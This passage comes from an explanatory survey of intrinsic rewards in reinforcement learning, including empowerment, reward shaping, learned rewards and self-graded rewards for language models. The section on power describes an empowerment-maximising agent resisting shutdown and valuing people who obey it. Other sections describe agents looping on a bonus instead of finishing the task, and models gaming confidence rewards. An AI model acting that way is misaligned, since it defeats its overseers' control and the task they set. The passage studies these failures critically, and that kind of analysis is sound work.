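Belikov's September 2026 research agenda compares how these rewards fail and suggests combining them. Prediction error gives reward for H(S′ | A, s), the uncertainty about the next state that remains once the agent has chosen its action. Empowerment subtracts that uncertainty, so it gives no reward for static. A novelty reward can draw the agent away from a controllable toy and push DIAYN's skills away from the starting point. DIAYN does not specify the order in which to use its skills, and Belikov suggests choosing between them by their empowerment over a longer period.

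If an agent adds empowerment and prediction error with equal weights, the term H(S′ | A, s) cancels and leaves H(S′ | s). This is 3 bits for both the random television and the one with a working remote, so the agent could get stuck on either.

Belikov thinks better information-based rewards alone probably can't keep agents away from controllable toys, and proposes changing the environment. Every action would use energy, and low energy would make the agent's movements less predictable, which would lower its empowerment. The agent would then have a reason to stop playing and look for food, even though food carries no reward of its own. The agenda proposes experiments but reports no results.

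### The objection about power

Empowerment rewards an agent for keeping its options open, and therefore for acquiring power, though it can seem harmless in a grid world. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) lists accumulating money and becoming the leader of a gang among the drives that empowerment is supposed to unify. Aubret and colleagues likewise observe that a person with many resources can do more than a poor person.

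Alexander Turner and colleagues have argued that most reward functions favour keeping options open, because options help with many tasks. In those cases power is a means to something else, and an agent may have no use for more of it once it can complete its task, whereas an agent that maximises empowerment seeks power for its own sake. Such an agent has a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would leave it with 0 bits of empowerment, as a sealed cell would. People who interfere unpredictably also lower its empowerment, while a person who reliably obeys any of eight orders gives it 3 bits, as the remote control does.

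The objection is weak for an agent that looks three steps ahead on a small grid, because it has little opportunity to gain power over anyone. It is much stronger for a capable agent with a long planning horizon, because the formula doesn't specify how much control is enough.

### Empowering a person instead

One reply is to compute empowerment for a person and reward an assistant for raising it. If someone stands in a corner with a box blocking one of the two ways out, their empowerment is 1 bit. The assistant can raise it to 1.58 bits by moving the box, without knowing where the person wants to go.

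In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues introduced a method for assisting people by increasing their empowerment. It estimated empowerment from how widely the end points of random action sequences varied. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, developed a version for more complex environments, including *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking game. They use effective empowerment, the mutual information between the actions a person actually takes and the states that follow. They prove that, over a long enough horizon, raising effective empowerment also raises a lower bound on the person's average reward. The proof assumes that people choose better actions more often, can reach every state and have goals spread evenly over all states. Real goals are much less evenly spread, so an assistant might keep open options that nobody wants.

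Calculating empowerment from people's actual behaviour creates another difficulty. If someone always takes the same action in a given situation, their effective empowerment there is zero, however many alternatives they have, because the action carries no information. Taken literally, the reward favours situations in which people vary their actions, even if they already know what they want.

Helping one person can also reduce another's control. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in a 5-by-5 grid with movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walked to goals that reappeared elsewhere once reached. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts and shows how often the bystander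 ended up with less effective empowerment than with a randomly acting assistant.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues count any loss, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander might do worse than a random one in about half the layouts. The figures near 50% are therefore weak evidence of harm, while the 96% is much stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues suspect that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that made the user's goal harder to infer, and froze the bystander to remove it. The assistant that maximised empowerment had less reason to do this because it modelled the bystander as moving at random.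 Its lower figure may depend on that assumption, and an assistant that could predict the benefit of freezing people might behave differently.

The assistant can cause this harm without intending to, as it did in the layouts with the largest losses. In one, it stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, it left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there.

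Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. Of 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. With more bystanders, the assistant would need to know what actions each of them can take. The sum gave both people equal weight, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

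## Combining a self-generated reward with the task reward

An agent with a task is usually trained on the sum r = r_ext + β·r_int, where r_ext is the task reward, r_int is the self-generated reward, and β sets the weight of the latter. The best policy is then the one that earns the highest total, even if it never completes the task.

### The endless loop

Suppose an agent stands next to an exit. Leaving earns a task reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can also walk around a small loop, which takes one step and earns a bonus of 0.05, with β already included. With γ = 0.99, looping forever is worth

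0.05 + 0.05·0.99 + 0.05·0.99² + … = 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5

Leaving at once is worth 1. Leaving after t loops is worth 5 − 4·0.99^t, which rises with every extra loop, so an agent that learned the best policy would loop forever. Further training therefore can't correct this.

A constant bonus of b per step has this effect whenever b/(1 − γ) is greater than 1. The limit for b is 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.1 at γ = 0.9, so a smaller bonus is enough to distract an agent that gives more weight to the future. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) describe a similar case from 1998, in which researchers rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for moving towards a goal. The agent rode in small circles and kept earning the reward without reaching the goal.

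A bonus that fades with visits does less damage. If the nth loop gives 0.05/n, looping forever is worth only 0.23, so the agent will leave eventually. But waiting one step reduces the reward for leaving by only 0.01, from 1 to 0.99, and each of the first four loops gives more than that. The best policy is therefore to loop four times and then leave, for a total of 1.06. With a slower-fading bonus of 0.05/√n, the agent should loop 24 times. The delay disappears with experience if the visit count covers the agent's whole lifetime, but it returns in every episode if the count restarts.

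### Potential-based shaping

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of extra reward that never changes which policy is best. The designers choose a potential Φ, which assigns a number to each state. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent receives

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that runs from s_0 to s_N, the discounted extra reward is

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

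Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the designers set the potential to zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s_0) remains. In a task that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero if the potential is bounded. The agent can't influence its starting state, so the extra reward changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged, a property called policy invariance.

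The same argument applies to any later state. If Q(s, a) is the return for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, the new return is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, so the best action in s doesn't change.

In the loop example, staying beside the exit would give a bonus of 0.99Φ − Φ = −0.01Φ, so a bonus of 0.05 requires a potential of −5. Leaving then adds 0 − (−5) = 5 to the task reward. Looping forever is still worth 5, but leaving is now worth 6, so the difference is 1, as it was without any bonus.

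Ng and his co-authors suggested using each state's true value as its potential, if the designers know it. In the three-cell corridor from the first section, where γ is 0.9 and the values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, every step right would then earn a total of zero, and every step left would bring an immediate penalty of between 0.08 and 0.19. The agent could learn the way out without having reached the exit, but designers who know these values have already solved the task.

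### Bonuses that depend on history

Most intrinsic rewards don't have this form. A novelty bonus is never negative, so no later penalty cancels it. The bonus for the same step also changes as the agent gains experience, so no fixed function Φ(s) can reproduce it.

Forbes and colleagues extend the theorem to potentials that may depend on the agent's whole history. Their simplest method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), adds each bonus as usual and deducts all of them at the last step of the episode. It increases the deductions to offset discounting, so a bonus of 0.05 received ten steps earlier becomes a deduction of 0.055. Generalized Reward Matching (GRM) can deduct a bonus sooner, for example after ten steps.

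The proof requires that the episode end and that the method deduct each bonus exactly once, in full and never in advance. The bonus at one step also can't depend on what the agent does later. Prediction error and random network distillation (RND) meet this last requirement, but most rewards based on empowerment do not. When all these conditions hold, the bonuses still to come cancel against their own deductions, leaving only the deductions for earlier bonuses, which the agent's present action can't change.

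An agent that foresaw the deductions would ignore the bonuses. Forbes and colleagues argue that the method helps because the agent learns about a bonus faster than about a distant deduction, so it explores in the meantime.

They tested this in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was a constant divided by the number of visits in the current episode. With a constant of 0.02 and γ = 0.995, the results after 10 million steps were:

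| Bonus | Average episode length |
|---|---|
| None | 635 (did not learn the task) |
| Plain | 60.5 |
| Deducted at the end | 636 (did not learn the task) |
| Deducted at the end, average bonus removed | 51.8 |
| Deducted after ten steps, average bonus removed | 37.1 |

The agent with the plain bonus learned the task but took over 60% more steps than the best agent in the table, which fits the incentive to delay in the loop example. Deducting the bonuses at the end failed. This puts a large penalty on the last step, so the agent may first learn that states near the goal are bad. Subtracting the average bonus at every step reduces this problem. All three methods with deductions have the same guarantee, but it covers only which policies are optimal, not whether training will find one.

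Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, report that despite their guarantee, neither PBIM nor GRM outperformed plain RND in a harder game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. They point out that a potential is sufficient for policy invariance but not necessary. For example, a loop that gives a bonus of 0.005 a step is worth only 0.5 in total, so leaving the loop remains the best choice even though nothing cancels the bonus. Their method, ADOPS, compares the agent's estimates of future task reward and future bonus, and adjusts the bonus only where it would change which action is best. They report that it did better than plain RND in the same game. ADOPS's guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates, which are likely to be poor while the agent has seen little task reward.

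### Fixed and decaying weights

A simpler approach is to adjust β. A fixed β usually has to be tuned for each task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, tried several weights for RND on a selection of Atari games, and none improved scores consistently. Making the bonus about as large as the task reward helped a great deal in *James Bond* but hurt in *Yars' Revenge*. Exploration difficulty was a poor guide to the right weight, since *James Bond* counts as easy to explore.

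The weight can also shrink during training, for instance according to

β_t = β_0(1 − κ)^t

where κ sets the speed. In the loop example, leaving becomes the best choice once β has fallen below a fifth of its initial value. Another method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, reduces the weight in equal steps until it reaches zero, so the agent finishes its training on the task reward alone. The designers have to choose the schedule in advance. If the weight falls too early, the agent may not have found the exit yet, and if it falls too late, there may not be enough time to unlearn the looping. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, this method also failed to beat plain RND.

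### Separate values and separate policies

In *RLeXplore*, Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024) compared separate value estimates for the bonus and the task reward, as in RND, with a single estimate for their sum. In a maze where an agent without a bonus never found the goal, agents with a bonus did much better with two estimates than with one. When the maze changed every episode, the agent without a bonus reached the goal about half the time, and adding a bonus did not significantly improve on that.

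Estimating the task reward and the bonus separately makes learning easier because changes in the bonus no longer disturb the estimate of task reward. But the policy still trains on the sum of the two, so an agent beside the exit would prefer to loop rather than leave.

Separate policies do change the objective. One policy explores with the bonus, another learns from the same experience using only the task reward, and the designers keep the second. Never Give Up does this on a larger scale, with 32 policies, one of which has a bonus weight of zero. The weakness is that the second policy depends on what the first one does, so if the exploring policy loops forever, the second gets no examples of leaving the loop.

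In 2021, Lukas Schäfer and colleagues proposed using two policies, one for exploring and one trained only on the task reward. Chen and colleagues adapted this to random network distillation (RND) by penalising the exploring policy for moving too far from the task-only policy. On games where RND normally helps, their agent's average score relative to an agent without a bonus was 1.5, compared with 427 for a similar agent that maximised the plain sum of the task reward and the bonus. The penalty may have kept the exploring policy close to a task-only policy that had not found any reward.

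### A constraint on lost task reward

Chen and colleagues propose a method called Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). It maximises the sum of both rewards under the condition that the agent earns as much task reward as the best possible policy would. Nobody knows that maximum in advance, so EIPO trains a task-only policy as a stand-in and compares it with a mixed policy, which in effect maximises

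(1 + α)·r_ext + β·r_int

A larger α makes the bonus count for less. Training alternates between two stages:

1. The mixed policy acts, and the task-only policy learns from its experience.
2. When this stops bringing improvement, the task-only policy acts and the mixed policy learns.
3. At the end of the second stage, EIPO estimates how much task reward each policy earns. If the mixed policy earns less, α goes up, and if it earns more, α goes down.

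In the loop example, α would rise until it passed 4, and leaving would then be the best choice for the mixed policy too. The bonus never disappears, but its influence can become very small. EIPO assumes that the two policies are similar enough for one policy's experience to be used to estimate how well the other would do.

In a small test world, the task reward was at the top of the map. Dots in a corridor at the bottom changed position every episode, so the agent kept earning an RND bonus for going there. Plain RND did worse than an agent without a bonus, and EIPO did slightly better than both. Its α fell for about the first half million steps, then rose after a million steps, once the agent had found the task reward.

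In their main test, Chen and colleagues ran each method at least five times on each of 61 Atari games and measured how likely one method was to score higher than another. RND had a 0.49 probability of outscoring an agent without a bonus (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.52), so it was about as likely to score lower as higher. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of outscoring the agent without a bonus (0.62 to 0.67) and a 0.59 probability of outscoring RND with a decaying weight.

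This is good evidence that EIPO reduces the harm a bonus does in games where the agent doesn't need it, but weaker evidence that it helps with hard exploration. In the games where RND helps, EIPO averaged 436, compared with 427 for RND with rescaled task rewards, and the confidence intervals ran from about 100 to over 850. EIPO also rescaled the task reward, which alone slightly improved RND, so the constraint does not account for the whole improvement from 0.49 to 0.65. Preliminary tests with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) in place of RND gave less consistent gains.

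### A different weight for each state

EIPO uses one weight for the whole environment at any given time. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to choose a weight β(s) between 0.1 and 2 for each state:

r = r_ext + 0.001·β(s)·r_int

The network learns to increase the correlation between the weighted bonus and the discounted task reward that follows it. A small penalty pulls the weights towards 1. For example, if surprises tend to come before success near the key but not in an empty corner, the network should raise the weight near the key and lower it in the corner.

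Nguyen and Nguyen tested the method, ACWI, with an ICM bonus on five grid-world tasks. They ran it five times on each task and compared it with fixed weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2. They report that ACWI learned faster and more steadily on four tasks, but had no clear advantage on the fifth, a large empty room with a goal square. Almost every attempt in that room ended with no task reward, so the bonus had nothing to correlate with and the weights stayed close to 1.

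The results are hard to judge because the paper shows learning curves without a table of final scores. It also doesn't make clear whether the fixed weights were scaled by the same factor of 0.001. If they weren't, the comparison may mostly show that a much smaller bonus works better.

Correlation is also an imperfect measure of useful exploration. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is discounted to 0.95 five steps away and 0.61 fifty steps away. The network can therefore increase the correlation by raising the weight near the goal, whether or not exploring there helped the agent reach it. In two of the tasks, most weights fell towards the minimum of 0.1 late in training, which Nguyen and Nguyen interpret as a shift away from exploration. But multiplying every weight by the same factor leaves the correlation unchanged, so the training objective does not directly explain why the weights generally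 fell.

### How much the implementation matters

Comparisons between bonuses also depend on details that papers often treat as minor. Yuan and colleagues reimplemented eight intrinsic rewards and combined each with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. They then changed one implementation choice at a time, with ten runs for each setting, in *Super Mario Bros.* without any task reward and in a larger version of DoorKey.

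Normalisation had the largest effect. RND scored zero in *Super Mario Bros.* when its network inputs were only rescaled to between 0 and 1. The inputs also had to be centred on their running mean and divided by their running standard deviation, because otherwise the output of a random network may carry very little information about the image. Almost all the bonuses also failed to produce exploration unless their size was normalised.

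Other choices had less predictable effects. Orthogonal initialisation, a way of setting the initial network weights, helped most methods, but with RND it improved results in *Super Mario Bros.* and worsened them in DoorKey. Giving the policy a memory made some methods much worse. No single training frequency for the bonus networks was best everywhere.

Yuan and colleagues also compared their versions with earlier published results. In the table below, RIDE is a bonus for actions that cause large changes in learned features, and E3B is a bonus for novelty within an episode. The DoorKey figures are success rates, and the maze figures are average rewards.

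| Task | Bonus | Earlier result | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 16 × 16 | ICM | 0% | 60% |
| DoorKey, 16 × 16 | RND | 0% | 60% |
| DoorKey, 16 × 16 | RIDE | 25% | 12% |
| 200 mazes | E3B | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 200 mazes | ICM | 2.5 | 5.9 |
| 200 mazes | RND | 1.7 | 5.0 |

The methods' ranking changes on both tasks. RIDE was the only one of the three to succeed in the earlier DoorKey results, but it comes last in the new ones. E3B goes from first to last in the mazes. When a paper introduces a new bonus and reports that ICM or RND scores zero, the cause may therefore be a problem in the paper's own implementation of the older method.

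The new ranking is also provisional. The earlier results may come from agents with different learning algorithms and settings, so we can't tell from the table how much of each change is due to normalisation. Yuan and colleagues also used the same learning algorithm settings throughout, which may suit some bonuses better than others.

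## Learning the reward function itself

People chose the formula for every bonus described so far, even when an algorithm adjusts the bonus's weight. An algorithm can also search for or learn the reward function itself, if there is a way to tell which of two reward functions is better.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, proposed judging a reward function by how well an agent does over its whole life when it learns from that reward. They separate the reward r, which the agent tries to maximise, from a fitness measure F, which scores the agent's complete history h. The optimal reward function for a given agent is

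r* = argmax_r E[F(h)]

The average E covers the environments the agent might be placed in and the histories it might produce there. To score a reward function r, the search places an untrained agent in a randomly drawn environment, lets it learn from r for a full lifetime, and adds up its fitness. It repeats this in other environments and averages the results.

The fitness function F would be reproductive success in biology and whatever the designers want in engineering. Fitness is one of the candidates for the reward r, so the optimal reward can never do worse than using fitness as the reward, and the experiments tested whether it can do better.

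In the first, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Each meal added 1 to its fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 10% at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

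| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Just fed | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent therefore loses an extra 0.04 in reward per step while it is thirsty, although the fitness measure ignores thirst. Every reward function that beat the best eating-only reward function had such a penalty, and the benefit peaked sharply at 0.04. Some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agent didn't eat often enough.

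The second experiment hid food in two closed boxes, and the food escaped unless the agent ate it one step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, which made opening boxes worthwhile even without food. The agent spent the first half of its life learning to find and open the boxes, and began eating at almost its full rate as soon as food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating had to start learning when the food appeared.

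### Why fitness can be a poor reward

An agent that lived long enough and learned well enough would find the water and the boxes without extra reward. The extra reward helps because real learners have short lives, limited memory and imperfect models.

A later experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. A simulated bird searched for a worm at the end of one of three corridors. When it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor, and the bird could see a worm only when it was on the same square. The bird planned with a world model that treated its current observation as a complete description of the world, so it expected worms where it had found them before. With a reward for eating alone, it got stuck and ate an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, compared with 60.5 for a bird that moved at random.

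The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the bird had not taken recently from its current position. With this reward, the bird ate 408.7 worms. Its model was still wrong, but the bonus for less recent actions kept it moving from corridor to corridor. Potential-based shaping could not have produced this lasting change because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the policy that looked best to this bird left it stuck.

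Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied the limitation directly. Their bird could see the worm from anywhere but planned only a fixed number of steps ahead, and getting food could take up to eight steps. A separate reward helped birds that planned ahead by fewer than eight steps, in some cases as much as two more steps of planning would have. It didn't help birds that planned eight or more steps ahead, because a reward for eating already led to the best behaviour, or birds that didn't plan at all, because they ignored rewards and moved at random.

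Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never need a reward different from its designers' goal. If they are right, the best reward function depends on the learner as well as the task, and a reward that suits one agent may be unnecessary for a more capable one.

### Learning the reward by gradient

Exhaustively searching 54,000 reward functions would take more than a billion steps, even if each were tested for only one 20,000-step lifetime. Evolution is one alternative. According to *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022), Max Jaderberg and colleagues built intrinsic rewards from game points in 2019 and tuned them with an evolutionary method.

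Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, used gradients instead. In their method, LIRPG, a neural network with weights η produces the intrinsic reward, and a policy with weights θ learns from it. Each round has two updates:

1. The agent plays with its current policy. The inner update then moves θ in the direction that increases the sum of the task reward and the learned reward:

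θ′ = θ + α∇_θ J_ex+in(θ)

2. The outer update changes η to increase the task reward alone. It works out how η affected the new policy and how the new policy affects the task return, then multiplies the two:

∇_η J_ex = ∇_θ′ J_ex(θ′) · ∇_η θ′

Here J is the average return and α is the size of the inner step. The method reuses the first episode and corrects for the change in each action's probability, so the agent doesn't have to play a second episode with the new policy.

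To work through one full round, suppose an agent can step left or right. Stepping right gives a task reward of 1 and a learned reward of η = 0.2, while stepping left gives neither. The agent steps right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% at θ = 0. To keep the arithmetic short, the policy trains on the learned reward alone, and the step sizes for updating θ and η are both 1.

The average learned reward is ηp, and its gradient with respect to θ is ηp(1 − p) = 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The inner update therefore raises θ to θ′ = 0.05 and p to 51.2%. A small increase in η would raise θ′ by 0.25 times that increase. The average task reward is p, which grows at a rate of about 0.25 as θ′ increases. The outer gradient is the product of these two rates, 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06, so η rises from 0.20 to 0.26, and the next inner update will push the agent to the right more strongly. If stepping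 left had earned the task reward, η would have fallen to 0.14.

Zheng and colleagues added LIRPG to a standard agent and tested it on 15 Atari games. It improved the score on all 15, and on nine of them the gain was more than ten percentage points on a human-normalised scale. However, they plotted LIRPG's best results from a search over up to 24 settings and left the standard agent at its default settings, so tuning may account for some of the gain.

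The tests on five simulated robots are better evidence, because LIRPG was not tuned for each robot. The agents received their task reward in a lump every 20 steps, which made it hard to tell which actions had earned it. LIRPG learned a reward for every step and did significantly better than the standard agent on four robots, but worse on the fifth. On three of the five, a policy trained on the learned reward alone did about as well as one trained on both rewards. The task reward still shaped the first policy's behaviour through the outer update.

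### Exploration that carries over to new agents

LIRPG learns a reward during one agent's lifetime on one task. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to many lifetimes. Each new agent starts with a random policy and a new task, and only the reward function carries over. The policy trains on the learned reward alone, while the outer update adjusts the reward function to maximize total task reward over the whole lifetime, which may include hundreds of episodes. The reward network also has a memory of everything that has happened in that lifetime.

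One test world contained three objects, and an agent could collect one per episode. In each lifetime, object A had a fixed value between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. Always choosing C earns 0.25 per episode on average. Trying A earns 0 on average, so a measure based on single episodes would discourage it. But an agent that tries both and then keeps choosing the better one earns an average of about 0.40 in each later episode. The learned reward encouraged new agents to collect A and C in the first few episodes, then whichever was worth more, and discouraged them from collecting B throughout.

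In a set of rooms with a hidden goal, the learned reward encouraged agents to visit new places until they found the goal, and then to return to it directly. A count-based bonus and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) continued to encourage exploration after the agent had found the goal. The reward network learned to reward novelty while it was useful in those rooms and to stop when it no longer was, without being explicitly programmed to do either.

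In another test, A and C swapped values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalise the agent's current favourite, which made its policy more random and easier to change. This reward was fitted to the swap schedule of its training tasks, so it would presumably mislead an agent if the swaps came at other times.

The learned reward also helped agents it had not been trained with: agents whose left-right and up-down controls were reversed, agents that could also move diagonally, and agents that used a different learning algorithm. It worked for them because it rewarded changes in the agent's situation, whatever action had caused them. RL², which transfers a trained policy instead of a reward, did better when the agent was unchanged but poorly when the controls were reversed.

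All of these worlds were small grids, and the new agents faced tasks from the same range as the training tasks. The hand-designed bonuses also were not trained on earlier lifetimes. The experiments therefore show that a reward function can store useful knowledge about exploration, but they do not show that learning one takes less experience than designing one.

### Language models as reward designers

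Language models can supply knowledge that would otherwise take many lifetimes to acquire. In Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, GPT-4 receives a task description and a simulator's source code, then writes several reward functions as computer programs. A separate reinforcement learning algorithm trains an agent with each program, and Eureka ranks the agents by a task score that people wrote. GPT-4 then receives the best program and a summary of its training results, and writes improved versions. Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Because Eureka selects programs by the task score, this is evidence that it can search effectively under a given measure, but not that it can decide what the robot should do.

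In Motif, from the same year, Martin Klissarov and colleagues used a language model to compare pairs of event messages from *NetHack*, a difficult dungeon game. The model chose the message that suggested better play, a second network learned to turn these choices into a reward, and a separate agent trained on that reward. With this reward alone, the agent scored higher in the game than an agent trained to maximise the score. Yu and colleagues classify the reward as intrinsic, but it depends on what the language model learned from human writing. Motif's language model judges what happens to another agent, whereas some later systems score their own answers.

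Other work keeps the reward fixed and learns how an agent should learn from it. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues published DiscoRL, in which a neural network learns the update rule that trains the agents. The outer update works much as it does in LIRPG, adjusting the rule so that agents trained with it collect more task reward. A rule discovered on Atari games outperformed human-designed rules on those games and also worked well in environments not used to discover it.

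### Is there always an outer measure?

These systems automate different parts of the design, but people still supplied something in each case:

| System | What it learned | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger and box experiments | Reward for each condition | Fitness, candidate rewards, learning algorithm |
| LIRPG | Reward for each observation and action | Task reward, learning algorithm |
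| Lifetime version of LIRPG | Reward based on the agent's history | Task reward, range of tasks, length of a lifetime |
| Eureka | Reward program | Task description, task score, simulator |
| Motif | Reward for game messages | Instructions to the language model, messages to compare |
| DiscoRL | Rule for updating the agent | Task rewards, training environments |

The table suggests a general argument. If a reward function can change, something has to determine which changes persist. A second learned measure could do this, but then something would have to determine how that measure changes, and so on. The chain has to end in a measure the system did not learn. Otherwise, the changes are arbitrary and there is no reason to call them improvements.

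Motif fits the argument less well than the others because nothing compares its reward with the game score during training. People influence the reward earlier, through the language model's instructions and training text.

Evolution is a more serious counterexample. Belikov points out that nature does not define a reward function for organisms, yet evolution must have given them some kind of preferences. Simulations can work the same way. In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman built a simulated world where each agent inherited a network that evaluated its situation, and learned from those evaluations. Agents that gathered enough energy reproduced, and those that ran out died. No program scored the agents or ranked their evaluation networks.

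Survival in an evolving population differs from the fitness measure of Singh and colleagues, even if both can be called outer measures. Singh and colleagues fix their measure before the search begins and can score each agent separately. In an evolving population, the success of a reward function depends on the other agents. A reward for stealing food may spread while most agents gather food, then die out once most of them steal. So there may be no fixed ranking of reward functions for the population to move up.

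The counterexample therefore shows that no one has to specify what counts as a good reward, but not that agents can decide this themselves, because the world still determines which of them survive. In a simulation, people also write the world's rules, including how much energy an action uses and when an agent can reproduce.

Survival also gives designers little control over the result. An agent that hides and eats very little may survive as well as one that solves problems. Belikov suggests that evolution nevertheless tends towards greater intelligence, and notes that highly social insects make up about half of all insect biomass but only about 2% of insect species. This is weak evidence, because biomass measures the success of the social species, not their intelligence. To get a particular skill from an evolving population, designers would have to make survival depend on it, which again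 means specifying a measure from outside.

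## Language models that grade their own answers

People who train language models to reason usually supply the outside measure as a list of correct answers or a set of tests. The model is the policy. Its state is the question plus everything it has written so far, and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

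1. The model writes several responses to the same question, for example eight.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the code in the response, and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of the eight responses are right, each right one gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.
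4. An update makes the tokens in responses with positive scores more likely, and those in responses with negative scores less likely.

The program in step 2 is an external check that doesn't work for questions whose answers nobody knows. Several groups have therefore replaced it with a reward that the model computes from its own outputs, while keeping the rest of the method.

### Rewards without an answer key

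One substitute is the model's confidence. Before writing the token at position t, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Call this set of probabilities p_t. In 2025, Xuandong Zhao and colleagues introduced Intuitor, which rewards a response of T tokens for its self-certainty, or how far these probabilities are on average from a uniform distribution U:

r = (1/T) · Σ KL(U ‖ p_t)

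Other methods reward low entropy, where the entropy H measures how spread out the probabilities are:

r = −(1/T) · Σ H(p_t)

With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the two rewards for a single position would be:

| Probabilities | Low-entropy reward | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | −1.39 | 0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | −0.94 | 0.43 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | −0.17 | 2.08 |

The low-entropy reward can't rise above zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit because it keeps growing as unlikely tokens become less likely. Neither reward uses the correct answer. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares these two rewards with two others: the average log probability of the tokens the model wrote, and the gap between its two most likely tokens.

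Another substitute is agreement among the model's own samples. Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues published in 2025, gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most frequent one in the group, and 0 otherwise. If five of eight responses end in 12, two in 15 and one in 7, the five ending in 12 earn the reward. A softer version sets each response's reward to the fraction of samples with the same answer, here 5/8, 2/8 and 1/8. Voting needs answers that a program can compare, so it suits mathematics better than programming, where two correct solutions may look different.

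The model can also act as a judge, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) by Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, which predates Intuitor and TTRL. Their model responds to an instruction and grades its own responses, and training favours those with higher grades. A judge can grade an essay, which has no final answer to count, but training also changes the judge because it is the same model.

### Certainty and curiosity

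These rewards are intrinsic, but they have nearly the opposite aim to curiosity, because they keep a model close to what it already finds likely instead of leading it towards what it can't yet predict. An agent rewarded for surprise might earn −log p when it observes something it gave probability p. The log-probability reward in Jin and colleagues' comparison is +log p, averaged over the response. An observation with a probability of 10% would therefore earn 2.3 for surprise, while a token with the same probability would count as −2.3 in the average.

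A curious agent predicts its environment, whereas a language model with a confidence reward predicts its own next token. The model can therefore raise its reward by writing more predictable text, without receiving new information about the question. A learning-progress reward also increases when uncertainty falls, but it measures the fall against observations that the agent does not write.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes EVOL-RL, a method that combines majority voting with a reward for responses that differ in meaning. The added reward is meant to counteract the collapse that confidence rewards can cause.

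### How voting sharpens a model's answers

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse what majority voting does to the answers to a single question. They start from a standard training objective, which maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

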